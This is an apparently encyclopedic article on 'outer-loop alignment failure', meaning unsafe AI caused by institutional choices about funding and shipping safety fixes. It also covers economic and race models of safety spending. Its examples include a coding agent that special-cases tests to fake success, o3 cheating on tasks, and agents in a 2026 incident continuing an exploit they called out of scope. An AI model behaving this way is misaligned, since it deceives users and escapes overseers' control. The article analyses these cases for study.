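# Outer-loop alignment failure: how institutions' incentives to fund and prioritise safety research can produce unsafe AI

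## What an outer-loop alignment failure is

An outer-loop alignment failure is unsafe AI that results from how people and institutions decide what to fund, build, check and release. For example, a company may know how to fix a dangerous fault but judge the fix too expensive, or a funder may reject the project that would have found a fix. Most research on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, focuses instead on what developers train the system to do and what it actually learns.

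The name builds on two older terms, outer alignment and inner alignment, which make sense only with some idea of how training works.

### How developers train a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. Nobody sets these by hand. Developers choose an objective, meaning a rule that scores the model's behaviour, and a learning algorithm that changes the parameters so that the score improves. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. The model attempts a batch of tasks, and the objective turns the attempts into one number, the loss, where lower is better. The algorithm then works out for every parameter whether a slightly larger value would raise or lower the loss, and moves all of them a small step in the helpful direction:

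θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

In this formula, θ is the whole set of parameters, θ′ the same set after the step, L the loss, ∇L the list of its slopes (one for each parameter), and η the size of the step. Training repeats this step a very large number of times. For systems that take a series of actions, such as coding agents, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm raises a reward instead of lowering a loss.

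The algorithm responds only to the score, so anything the developers want but don't build into the score has no effect on the result. Once training ends, the score is no longer used, and the model's behaviour depends on whatever its parameters have come to encode.

Each of these facts creates a gap, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named the two gaps. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the objective that developers train on and what they intend. The inner alignment problem arises when the trained network itself searches among possible plans for ones that serve some goal. No programmer wrote that goal; the network learned it because it happened to produce good scores during training. The problem is to close the gap between this learned goal and the training objective. Many writers now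 use "inner alignment" more loosely, to mean that the goal a system has learned matches its training objective, whether or not the system runs a search. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023), for instance, defines inner alignment by the specification that a system's behaviour reflects.

A toy case from Hubinger and colleagues illustrates the second gap. An agent in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so training on those mazes cannot distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently navigate to the red objects, even though the reward correctly specified the goal of reaching a door. Hubinger and colleagues also offer human evolution as a looser analogy, which they say would not survive close scrutiny. Natural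 selection favoured genetic fitness, but it produced people who can decide not to have children.

### The loop around training

Before anyone trains the maze agent, people choose which questions to research and decide that the agent is worth building. They pick its objective and tests, and settle how long testing will last and what result would stop a release. Then they release the system or hold it back. Revenue, complaints and sometimes accidents follow, and these shape the next budget and the next model. This cycle is the outer loop. It has feedback, as training does, but executives, research managers, investors, foundations and governments make the adjustments instead of an algorithm, and each has its own aims.

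The older terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" were not meant to cover outer-loop failures. *AI Alignment* puts assurance (checking how well aligned a trained system is) and governance outside the outer/inner split, and treats both as work that continues throughout a system's life. The reference entry *Outer Alignment*, on the forum LessWrong, confines its term to the choice of a reward function and calls choosing a training target wisely a separate issue. Despite the similar names, "outer alignment" refers to a scoring rule, while "outer loop" refers to a set of human decisions.

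The term "outer-loop failure" has a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, it means that a working safety method exists and the people in charge do not use it. A method counts as working if it reliably reduced the harm in question when tested. If it had to guarantee safety under all conditions, no failure involving today's general-purpose models would qualify, because no such method exists for them.

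In the broad sense, an outer-loop alignment failure occurs when nobody finds the method that would have made an AI safe, because nobody funded or prioritised the research needed to find it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a possible failure of this kind in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* One way that using AI systems to do alignment research could fail, he writes, is through a shortage of time, data, staff or computing power, which a developer has to divide among its projects. He finds this kind of failure "unfortunately plausible".

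In the broad sense, technical alignment has not succeeded, and the released model has an ordinary outer or inner fault because of the institution's choice. In the strict sense, the released model also has a technical fault, but somebody already had a fix for it. "Outer" and "inner" describe where the fault is in the system, while "outer-loop" refers to the decision that left it in place, so one accident can be both an inner failure and an outer-loop failure. If a company funds the right research generously and the research fails, the failure is only technical.

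### One coding agent, four failures

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that takes a description of a program, writes the code and runs tests on it. A customer asks it to repair payroll software. The agent reports success and every test passes, but the code is wrong, because the agent wrote it to recognise the test cases and return the expected answers. At least four explanations could account for this.

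In one example of an outer failure, a company wanted correct code, but its training reward counted passed tests. The model could earn full marks by special-casing the tests, and training strengthened that habit.

Another case was an inner failure, in which the reward was sound but the agent learned the wrong goal. Reviewers checked every program in training for correctness, and a program that merely fooled the tests earned nothing. But the training tests were so thorough that correct programs passed and incorrect ones failed. "Write correct code" and "make the tests pass" therefore always earned the same reward, as with the doors and the red objects, and the agent learned to make the tests pass. The customer's tests were less thorough, so a program could pass them without being correct.

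The third story can start from either fault. The company's engineers noticed the problem and built a second model that reads each program and rejects special-casing. It worked in tests, but it raised the compute for each job by 20%. With a fixed stock of chips, the company would have had to turn away one job in six. The managers shipped without the second model, which is an outer-loop failure in the strict sense.

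The last story is an outer-loop failure in the broad sense, because the fix was never built. A small team had proposed to study why agents game their tests, but the company cut the project after two months to move its staff to a product launch. If the project had continued, the team would have built the reviewing model.

| Version | Where the fault lies | What evidence would reveal it | Who can repair it |
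|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | In the reward, which pays for passed tests | Training records in which special-cased programs earned high reward | The people who design the reward |
| Inner | In the goal the agent learned under a sound reward | Training records in which cheating earned nothing, together with cheating on new kinds of task | Researchers who can vary the training tasks and test how the agent generalises |
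| Outer-loop, strict | In the decision to ship without a tested fix | Test results and cost estimates dated before the release, and a record of who decided | Managers and the board; customers or regulators who can insist on the fix |
| Outer-loop, broad | In the decision to cut the research | Proposals and budgets, plus good reason to think the work would have succeeded | Whoever sets research budgets, inside the company or outside it, though only after a delay |

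The customer sees the same thing in all four cases, and even the first two rows are hard to tell apart from outside. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes makes this point about o3, a 2025 OpenAI model known for lying and cheating on tasks. Perhaps o3 got some training questions right by cheating and was rewarded for it. Or perhaps it couldn't cheat in training, but the training made it ruthless about getting results in general, which led it to cheat once people used it. Only someone with the training records could tell which happened.

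Records of behaviour are even less useful for the last two rows. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR called it a "misalignment incident". One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", noted that its peers were doing it, and concluded that they should continue. This is good evidence of a fault in the agents, but it is not evidence either way about whether OpenAI had a safeguard that it chose not to use, or had cut the work that would have produced one.

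Großmann also warns against inferring misalignment from a bad outcome alone. Aligned systems can cause harm by accident, and unless the relevant intention is specified beforehand, almost any harm can be called "unintended" afterwards. Negligence law is a better model because it judges an act by what the person could have known at the time, and institutions should be judged the same way. For example, a manager who released a system in March did not ignore a fix that engineers first tested in June.

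This standard is hard to meet for the broad sense. It requires evidence that somebody proposed the research in time, that the institution could have paid for it, and that it would probably have worked. The last is hard to show because the research was never done. The best evidence would be a rival that followed the cancelled plan and found the fix. Without something like that, the broad sense can explain any accident, since one can always say that more research would have prevented it. Documents alone can support a claim of strict failure, though companies rarely publish them.

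### Other names for the same idea

The label "outer-loop alignment failure" is rare, and no paper appears to have introduced it. The nearest wording is in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. The commenter writes that at the "outermost feedback loop", developers can check progress in capabilities against revenue, but have only fallible human judgement for alignment. The comment is about why capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, and it does not name a type of failure. The idea is common, however, and people have reached it through several lines of reasoning.

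Economists approach outer-loop alignment failure by asking whose goals an AI system serves. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker.

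They give an example of each failure. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and removes the variable "race" so that it will not discriminate. The program still discriminates because it infers race from names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, since the program did not do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. He learns that it sharply increases political polarisation but does not change course. This is a failure of social alignment, since the system did what Mark asked but had a harmful effect on society.

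Mark looks like a clear case of outer-loop failure, and strictly speaking he is one if a less polarising version was available. But the two ideas only partly overlap. The managers in the third coding story shipped an agent that does not do what they want, so direct alignment failed as well. An outer-loop failure also does not need an externality. A company that skips a fix and then loses its own payroll data has harmed mainly itself, and may just have made a mistake. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws finer distinctions, between the AI agent, its user, its developer and society, and describes six kinds of misalignment in which one party gains at another's expense. It notes that developers usually want to serve users but also have other goals, which can lead them to build systems that keep users engaged or dependent.

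A second route starts from the alignment tax, or safety tax, which is whatever a developer gives up in money, time or performance to make a system safe. In the third coding story, the tax is 20% more compute per job. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes a "greater alignment problem" that remains even if the technical methods succeed, because a huge variety of actors must still adopt them and will do so only if they add little to training costs and barely reduce performance.

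Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, treat unwillingness or inability to bear this tax as a way for a safety technique to fail, on a par with technical failures. Their example is a proposal to build nothing more advanced than the AI of 2010. This would be safe, since such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but it would not work as a plan because too many people gain from going further. They then take seven alignment techniques and ask which of seven conditions would make each one fail. Besides the tax, the conditions include sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to be aligned from early in training, and AI systems that collude. They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments.

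By Dung and Mai's account, the safety tax is clearly a weakness of only two of the seven techniques. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act, and which would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. The other is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person has to break every hard task into easier parts. They leave the question open for a third technique, in which two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The other four have a low safety tax, and one of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, even improves the product. Because alignment work can have commercial as well as protective value, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) argue in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that governments and others acting in the public interest should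 specifically support the part that reduces accidents and misuse.

More worryingly, the cheap techniques are also vulnerable to most or all of the six remaining conditions, going by Dung and Mai's discussion of each technique. Training on human ratings is vulnerable to five. Training on ratings from another AI and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, are vulnerable to all six. Scientist AI is clearly vulnerable to only one, an extreme growth in capability.

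This matters because developers hope to be safe by stacking several imperfect methods. Dung and Mai calculate that ten methods that each fail one time in ten, independently, all fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the probability is still one in ten, and nine of the methods have added nothing. A company that buys only cheap methods moves towards the one-in-ten figure. It can truthfully say that it uses many safeguards, but its refusal to pay for a different kind may still cause it to fail. Dung and Mai think private laboratories are unlikely to accept a high alignment tax, for fear of falling behind, but that publicly funded projects might.

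Other writers begin with institutions. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues that alignment would be enough for safety only if no catastrophe comes from the combined effects of many systems on society, and if the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubts both. He compares AI to nuclear technology, where the "alignment" problem is nearly solved. Reactors make power and bombs destroy cities when their owners want them to, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. He would put the effort into government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters. The economist Glen Weyl and others make a related argument, called *Reverse alignment*, that combining the wrong institutions with advanced, well-aligned AI would probably make outcomes worse.

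Großmann, writing in November 2026, extends Casper's first condition. Even if every AI system meets an agreed specification, the systems still change the society they work in, and these changes can reinforce themselves. For example, police who follow a prediction program patrol one district more heavily and observe more crime there, which leads the program to recommend more patrols. Alignment also may not carry over from single agents to groups. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. The agents were models trained to follow the written principles of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

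This evidence is suggestive at best because, as Großmann grants, none of the group studies established that the individual agents were fully aligned to begin with. It also covers a wider class of harm than outer-loop failure, which requires that someone declined to prevent the harm. A feedback effect that nobody could have foreseen therefore does not qualify. The police example becomes an outer-loop failure when the developer has measured the feedback loop, has a correction available and leaves it out.

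### Does "alignment" stretch to institutions?

A sceptic can reasonably object to calling this an alignment failure. A company has no equivalent of the loss function used in training, which somebody wrote down and anybody with access can inspect. Its shareholders, chief executive, safety team and sales team want different things and settle their differences by argument and rank, so it is unclear what the company could be misaligned with.

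The distinction between outer and inner alignment is unsettled even within machine learning. *Outer vs inner misalignment* acknowledges that it is hard to pin down and goes through several definitions in search of a better one. In an interview with Daniel Filan, quoted in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he mostly uses the terms for one kind of strategy, "a two step plan" in which the developer first finds an objective that captures what humans want well enough, then builds a system that has adopted that objective. For systems built some other way, "outer alignment" may not have a definite meaning. If the term fits only some approaches to training, it will hardly fit the decisions of an institution.

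The objection is partly right, because nobody can compute the distance between what a company pursues and what the public would want, and an institution's "objective function" is a metaphor. But people often describe organisations by their goals, and Korinek and Balwit defend this with a deliberately shallow definition of an agent as anything that it is useful to describe as pursuing goals. By this definition, a business that seeks profit and a university that seeks to advance research are both agents. For decades, and without needing a loss function, economists have studied how one party can get another to act in its interest when their goals differ and it cannot see everything the other does.

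The idea of an outer-loop failure also doesn't depend on the metaphor. In such a failure, the AI system is misaligned and the institution is the cause. Showing that the institution was the cause requires a decision, an alternative that was available at the time, and a link from the decision to the harm. In the third coding story, the decision was the release, the alternative was the tested fix, and the harm was the broken payroll software. Showing that a company's incentives were misaligned is not enough to establish an outer-loop failure, because people under bad incentives sometimes choose well.

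### Does institutional failure make technical work less important?

The other objection came from Byrnes, the researcher who wrote about o3, in the comments under Casper's post. He works on technical alignment and denies that people in his field think it is sufficient. He says the ones he knows talk about governance and competition constantly. His main complaint is that the post conflates two claims. He agrees that institutions are not ready for powerful AI, but he thinks it is false that technical alignment is already good enough or matters little, and that this does not follow from the first claim.

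Byrnes argues that to avoid extinction, humanity must either (A) never build superintelligent AI, or both (B) work out practices adequate to make it safe and (C) ensure that the relevant people follow them. He considers all three very hard. Casper thought a catastrophe was very unlikely to come from people following the best safety practices of the day. Byrnes also thinks it unlikely, but does not see this as a reason to neglect B. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses under weak precautions, but inventing strong ones was still not a waste of time. In his view, some people should make the strong precautions cheaper and easier to use while others press laboratories to adopt them.

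The two senses of outer-loop failure fit this scheme closely. In a strict failure, B holds for the harm in question but C does not. In a broad failure, B does not hold because nobody funded the work. If people conclude from strict failures that technical research can stop, they will produce broad ones. The safety tax also links B and C, since more companies will adopt a method with a lower tax, and finding one is technical work.

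Casper answered that he does not oppose alignment research. He thinks that leading companies and their allies give it more attention than its usefulness warrants, and that progress in it brings powerful AI sooner and makes misuse more harmful. He also wrote that existing methods are more likely than not good enough already. That last claim is the weakest part of his case. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which Dung and Mai quote, found that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs", and the agents in the hacking incident that METR investigated in 2026 continued an attack after noting that it was out of bounds. His nuclear comparison does little to support the claim either, because a bomb does not learn its purpose from examples, so reliable bombs are poor evidence that reliable AI is within reach.

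A different commenter objected to the word "neverending". This commenter argued that once AI systems far exceed human abilities, they will either have displaced people or made most coordination problems solvable, so the institutional struggle will last a few decades at most. Casper replied that he does not expect ordinary institutions to lose control in that way. Neither side can test its forecast yet, but the disagreement makes little difference to outer-loop failures, because on either view the decisions about what to fund and when to release fall within those decades.

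## Economic models of how much safety research would be enough

The claim that safety research is underfunded needs a benchmark for the right amount of funding. The broad sense of outer-loop failure needs one too, because it faults an institution for research it did not fund. A budget's size alone doesn't show whether it is too small or too large, because that also depends on how great the danger is and how well the research works. A few economists have tried to calculate the right amount.

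### What the lives at risk are worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which US government agencies set at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people. For example, if 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

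At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person. This is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to about 6% of GDP a year. But $100,000 is the upper limit only if the spending removes the whole risk. If it removes half the risk, the limit is $50,000, and if it removes none, no spending is justified.

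Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones argues only that people accept large costs to avoid risks of this size, not that 4% was the right amount.

To get from a ceiling to a best amount, Jones imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. This person should keep spending on the risk until the last dollar would do as much good if consumed. That gives the condition

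s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk that remains. The value of the person's remaining life, v, is measured in years of consumption; $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 2% of income.

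For the main estimates, Jones specifies how the risk responds to spending. Written in terms of s, the relationship is

δ(s) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest fraction of it that spending could remove, and T is the number of years until the risk arrives. The last parameter, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent one year's GDP on the problem. Jones's baseline sets δ₀ at 1%, φ and ξ at one half, and T at ten years. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

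If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share drops to 8.3%, and if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, it drops to 5.9%. The best share rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as numerous as the present population. Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the calculation 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or the spending barely reduced it. Gilson (2026) reports that 1% of GDP in the United States is more than $310 billion a year, and quotes Jones as saying "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

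But these percentages don't fit the $10 million figure. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at today's incomes. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The "best" programme would therefore cost around $40 million per statistical life saved. The mistake seems to be one of units. Jones values the remaining life at 180 years of consumption but compares this with only one year's sacrifice, although the spending lasts ten. If all ten years of sacrifice are counted, the best amount at the baseline values is zero. The random runs use the same formula, so their average is probably much too high as well.

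The underlying reasoning still holds. Spending 1% of GDP for one year costs $850 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.0085 percentage points. At Jones's baseline values, it would lower the risk by only about 0.0035 points. But if the initial risk were 5%, the lower of the two medians that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the same spending would lower it by about 0.017 points, more than enough to justify the cost. The spending would also be worthwhile at a 1% risk if it were two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes. Nobody has measured that effectiveness. Jones's starting guess is that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which is not obviously optimistic.

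The value-of-life approach sets a test for spending programmes that doesn't depend on caring about the distant future. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general. Both analyses set the benchmark for society as a whole. A company that bears only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe would calculate that it should spend much less.

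### How Gan's model turns compute into safety

Jones's equations don't model what the money buys. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single AI company that has to divide its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this model, a catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

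At what Gan calls full speed, the company puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and takeoff lasts 18 months. The total stock of compute doubles every six months. Capability research speeds up with the square root of the compute it gets, and as the company's models become better at research. A company that halved the share of compute for capability research would therefore work at 71% of full speed for a given stock of compute and level of capability, and would finish takeoff about four months later.

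Danger enters as a hazard, the rate per month at which the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet:

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

The first term, h, is the danger of operating a model of a given capability for a month. The second, k, is the danger of each step towards a more capable model. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the increase in capability. Slowing down adds to the first kind of danger, because the company spends more months at each level, but leaves the second unchanged.

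Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers both kinds of hazard. Every extra 0.69 of S (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard. The knowledge lasts, so a discovery in the second month still gives protection in the eighteenth. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39. If safety research halved the hazard throughout, H would fall to 0.69 and the probability to 50%.

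How fast knowledge grows depends on the safety share s, here a share of the company's total compute. In a month, S grows by 0.086 × y(s), where y is the learning multiplier:

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (s / 0.05)^0.5

The first 0.5 is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what the company finds out by studying models already in use. The rest rises with the square root of the safety share. If the company raises that share from 5% to 20%, it uses four times as much compute on safety but learns only 0.5 + 0.5 × √4 = 1.5 times as fast.

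| Safety share of total compute | Learning multiplier | Months needed to halve the hazard at a given capability and pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 55% | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.7 | 2.9 |

The square root is an assumption, though a common kind in economics, where the best projects usually come first. If it is roughly right, a company can't make up for lost time by spending heavily at the end. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much this matters when a regulator caps the hazard at about 5% a month. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from operating the scenario's final model would alone be 57 times the cap, so it has to halve almost six times. This would take at least 17 months if the company put all its compute into safety research. With the usual 5% of its compute it would take about 47 months, and with 20%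 about 31, which is still more than the 30 months Gan allows for the whole takeoff.

One way around this is to do the safety research first. In a plan that Gan calls learn-then-replay, the company stops capability research, puts everything into safety for some months, and then follows its original development path late. The stock of compute has grown in the meantime, so the path takes a smaller share of it. After a year's wait, capability research needs only 12.5% of compute to advance as fast as it would have with 50%. The version of the plan that stays within the cap with the smallest loss to customers waits seven and a half months, and they lose about 4% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

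### Who should give up the compute

In the allocation paper, Gan caps customers' losses rather than the hazard. Gan assumes that customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of their services during takeoff, and looks for the division of compute that makes a catastrophe least likely. Capability research keeps its 50% of compute, so no new model is delayed.

If the company holds the safety share constant, it can raise the share from 5% to 14.8% for this loss to customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. For the same loss, the probability falls to 51% if the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and tapers to 5% by the time capability has risen halfway. Customers lose less when the company diverts compute early, because there is little compute and the models are still weak, and early knowledge protects against nearly all of the danger.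 If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the constant share lowers it to 16% and the early research lowers it to 14%.

The company could also take the compute from capability research. Each unit moved this way cuts the total hazard by 25% more, because slower progress gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the compute freed when capability research is finished. The harm from the second delay depends on how much of the freed compute they could use.

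In Gan's scenario, the extra safety compute should come from customers if they will use more than 63.5% of all compute after takeoff. If they will use less, capability research should contribute as well. For example, customers should give up the compute if they will take over everything capability research had been using and end up with 95%, but research should contribute too if customers can use no more than their original 45%. In the second case, cutting research as well lowers the risk only from 51% to 50%. The source of the compute matters more when the sacrifice is larger. Once customers give up more than about 30% of the value of their services, taking each further unit of safety compute from capability research loses less value than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all of research's compute after takeoff.

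### How much rests on judgment

Several of the most important inputs are opinions from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative policy proposals from a group that forecasts AI development. In its worked example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of AI takeover. The chance falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The AI Futures Project describes itself as highly uncertain and gives these numbers "for the sake of example". It also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up, so Gan represents competition by limiting any delay to 12 months. The compute shares at full speed and the square roots are Gan's own assumptions.

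The most important number, the productivity of safety research, is derived from the 40% figure. Gan treats that figure as if it were the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, and calculates that safety knowledge would have to grow by 0.086 a month during the pause to produce it. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore shows what extra compute would achieve if a year's pause would have cut the risk to 40%, and is not evidence that safety research works. The same early spending leaves the risk at 58% if the pause would have cut it only to 50%, and at 43% if the pause would have cut it to 30%.

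Gan also varied the assumptions about how safety research works while keeping the underlying danger the same. The last column below shows the results when the company devotes a constant 14.5% of its compute to safety research.

| Assumption about safety research or danger | Risk with 5% in safety | Risk with 14.5% in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
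| Research is one and a half times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Learning grows with the amount of compute, not only its share | 59% | 35% |
| The danger continues after takeoff | 99.98% | 99.25% |

Tripling the safety share thus lowers the risk by 1 to 24 percentage points. It helps most when the research is productive and hardly at all when the research is weak, even though weak research leaves more risk. A high estimate of risk therefore doesn't justify a large safety budget unless the company or funder also has some reason to think the research will succeed.

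The 63.5% dividing line is the same whether the estimated full-speed probability is 5% or 90%, because only the relative effects of the two sources of compute matter, but it moves a great deal with other inputs. If customers' losses mount faster as their compute shrinks, the line can rise above 100%, which means capability research should contribute the compute no matter how much customers could use. The line reaches 97% if the company begins with 65% of its compute in capability research instead of 50%. Gan reads Anthropic's 2026 accounts as pointing towards the higher share, which would mean taking the compute from capability research.

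### When better alignment makes things worse

Jones assumes that more spending always lowers the risk. Gan tests one exception, in which each unit of safety compute also advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. The extra safety compute still lowers the risk, though to 59% rather than 58%. But in both models, new AI arrives whether or not it is safe enough to sell. Real companies decide whether to release a system, and better alignment can lead them to release one they would otherwise have held back.

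The "dangerous valley", as Guest and colleagues call it, is the range of risk in which a company wants to release a system but society as a whole would be better off if it didn't. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by releasing a system, and would lose everything it has, $100 billion, if the system caused a catastrophe. It will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. For society as a whole, including the company and its customers, the release is worth $50 billion, but a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, so society gains only if the chance is below 0.5%. In this example, the valley runs from 0.5% to 10%.

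Now suppose that researchers find a partly working method that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. The company had kept the system in the laboratory, but now releases it. The public's risk from its release rises from zero to 5%, even though the system itself is safer. If the researchers had lowered the chance to 0.4%, the release would have been good for both the company and society.

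The argument depends on a gap between the company's losses and society's, which is the externality that Korinek and Balwit describe. Guest and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with it. The first is to change the company's decision. A government could require a licence for risky systems and refuse it anywhere in the valley, or developers could agree in advance to give away extremely large profits, so that they would gain less from a gamble. The second is to reduce the number of companies able to make the decision, by restricting access to very large computing clusters and protecting the parameters of dangerous models from theft. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions might concentrate power.

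A developer can also enter the valley by mistake. Alignment work may make a system look safer than it is, or reduce the problems of today's models with methods that will fail on stronger ones. Guest and colleagues cite a robot that was trained to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold it. They recommend outside audits and releasing models in a way that lets the developer change or withdraw them later.

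They also raise Casper's two worries, that progress in alignment brings powerful AI sooner and that it makes misuse more harmful. The first could happen, for instance, if alignment made products profitable enough to pay for the next model. To limit this speed-up, they want funders to have outside experts challenge a project's claim to reduce risk, and perhaps to share some findings only with people who work on safeguards. To limit misuse, they would keep malicious groups from building or obtaining powerful systems.

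Guest and colleagues don't estimate how often any of this happens, and they still think alignment work is extremely valuable and these problems are manageable. The valley is a poor reason to cut safety research in general, since any method that lowers the risk from 20% to 0.4% may well have to pass through 5% on the way. It is a better reason to decide, before the partly working method arrives, who can block a release.

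## Race models of safety investment by competing companies

A company that would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe has a reason to take too much risk even without competitors. Competitors give it two more reasons, because they can use much of what it learns about safety without paying for it, and they may overtake it while it is being careful. Several economists have modelled these effects. They disagree about how much damage competition does, and in some markets it may even help.

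### Safety knowledge as a public good

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its producer can't easily stop others from using. Safety knowledge is only partly a public good, because a company can keep a method secret or charge for it. If five companies' models share a fault, and a $30 million research project would save each company $10 million in accidents, the project is worth $50 million to the industry. But a company that paid for it alone and published the results would lose $20 million, so each company would rather wait for a rival to do it. If a company did the research and kept the method secret, the other four companies' models would still have the fault.

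The usual remedy is for companies to share the cost of safety research. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes one attempt, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Forum funds independent safety research, and its members share information voluntarily. Felstead argues that companies should also exchange alignment methods directly, which would avoid duplicated work and raise the minimum standard across the industry. If one company's accident could ruin them all, each has some selfish reason to help make its rivals safer.

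The public-good problem produces outer-loop failures in the broad sense, because no one does the research. It doesn't explain why a company would leave a working method unused. To explain that, a model has to account for the time the method takes.

### How a close rival makes the leader less safe

The best-known model of this trade-off is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; later published in *AI & Society*). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

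A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Every team could choose complete safety, so any disaster in this model is an outer-loop failure in the strict sense.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its chance of success, and so its expected payoff, would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. Overtaking therefore pays when

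s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result.

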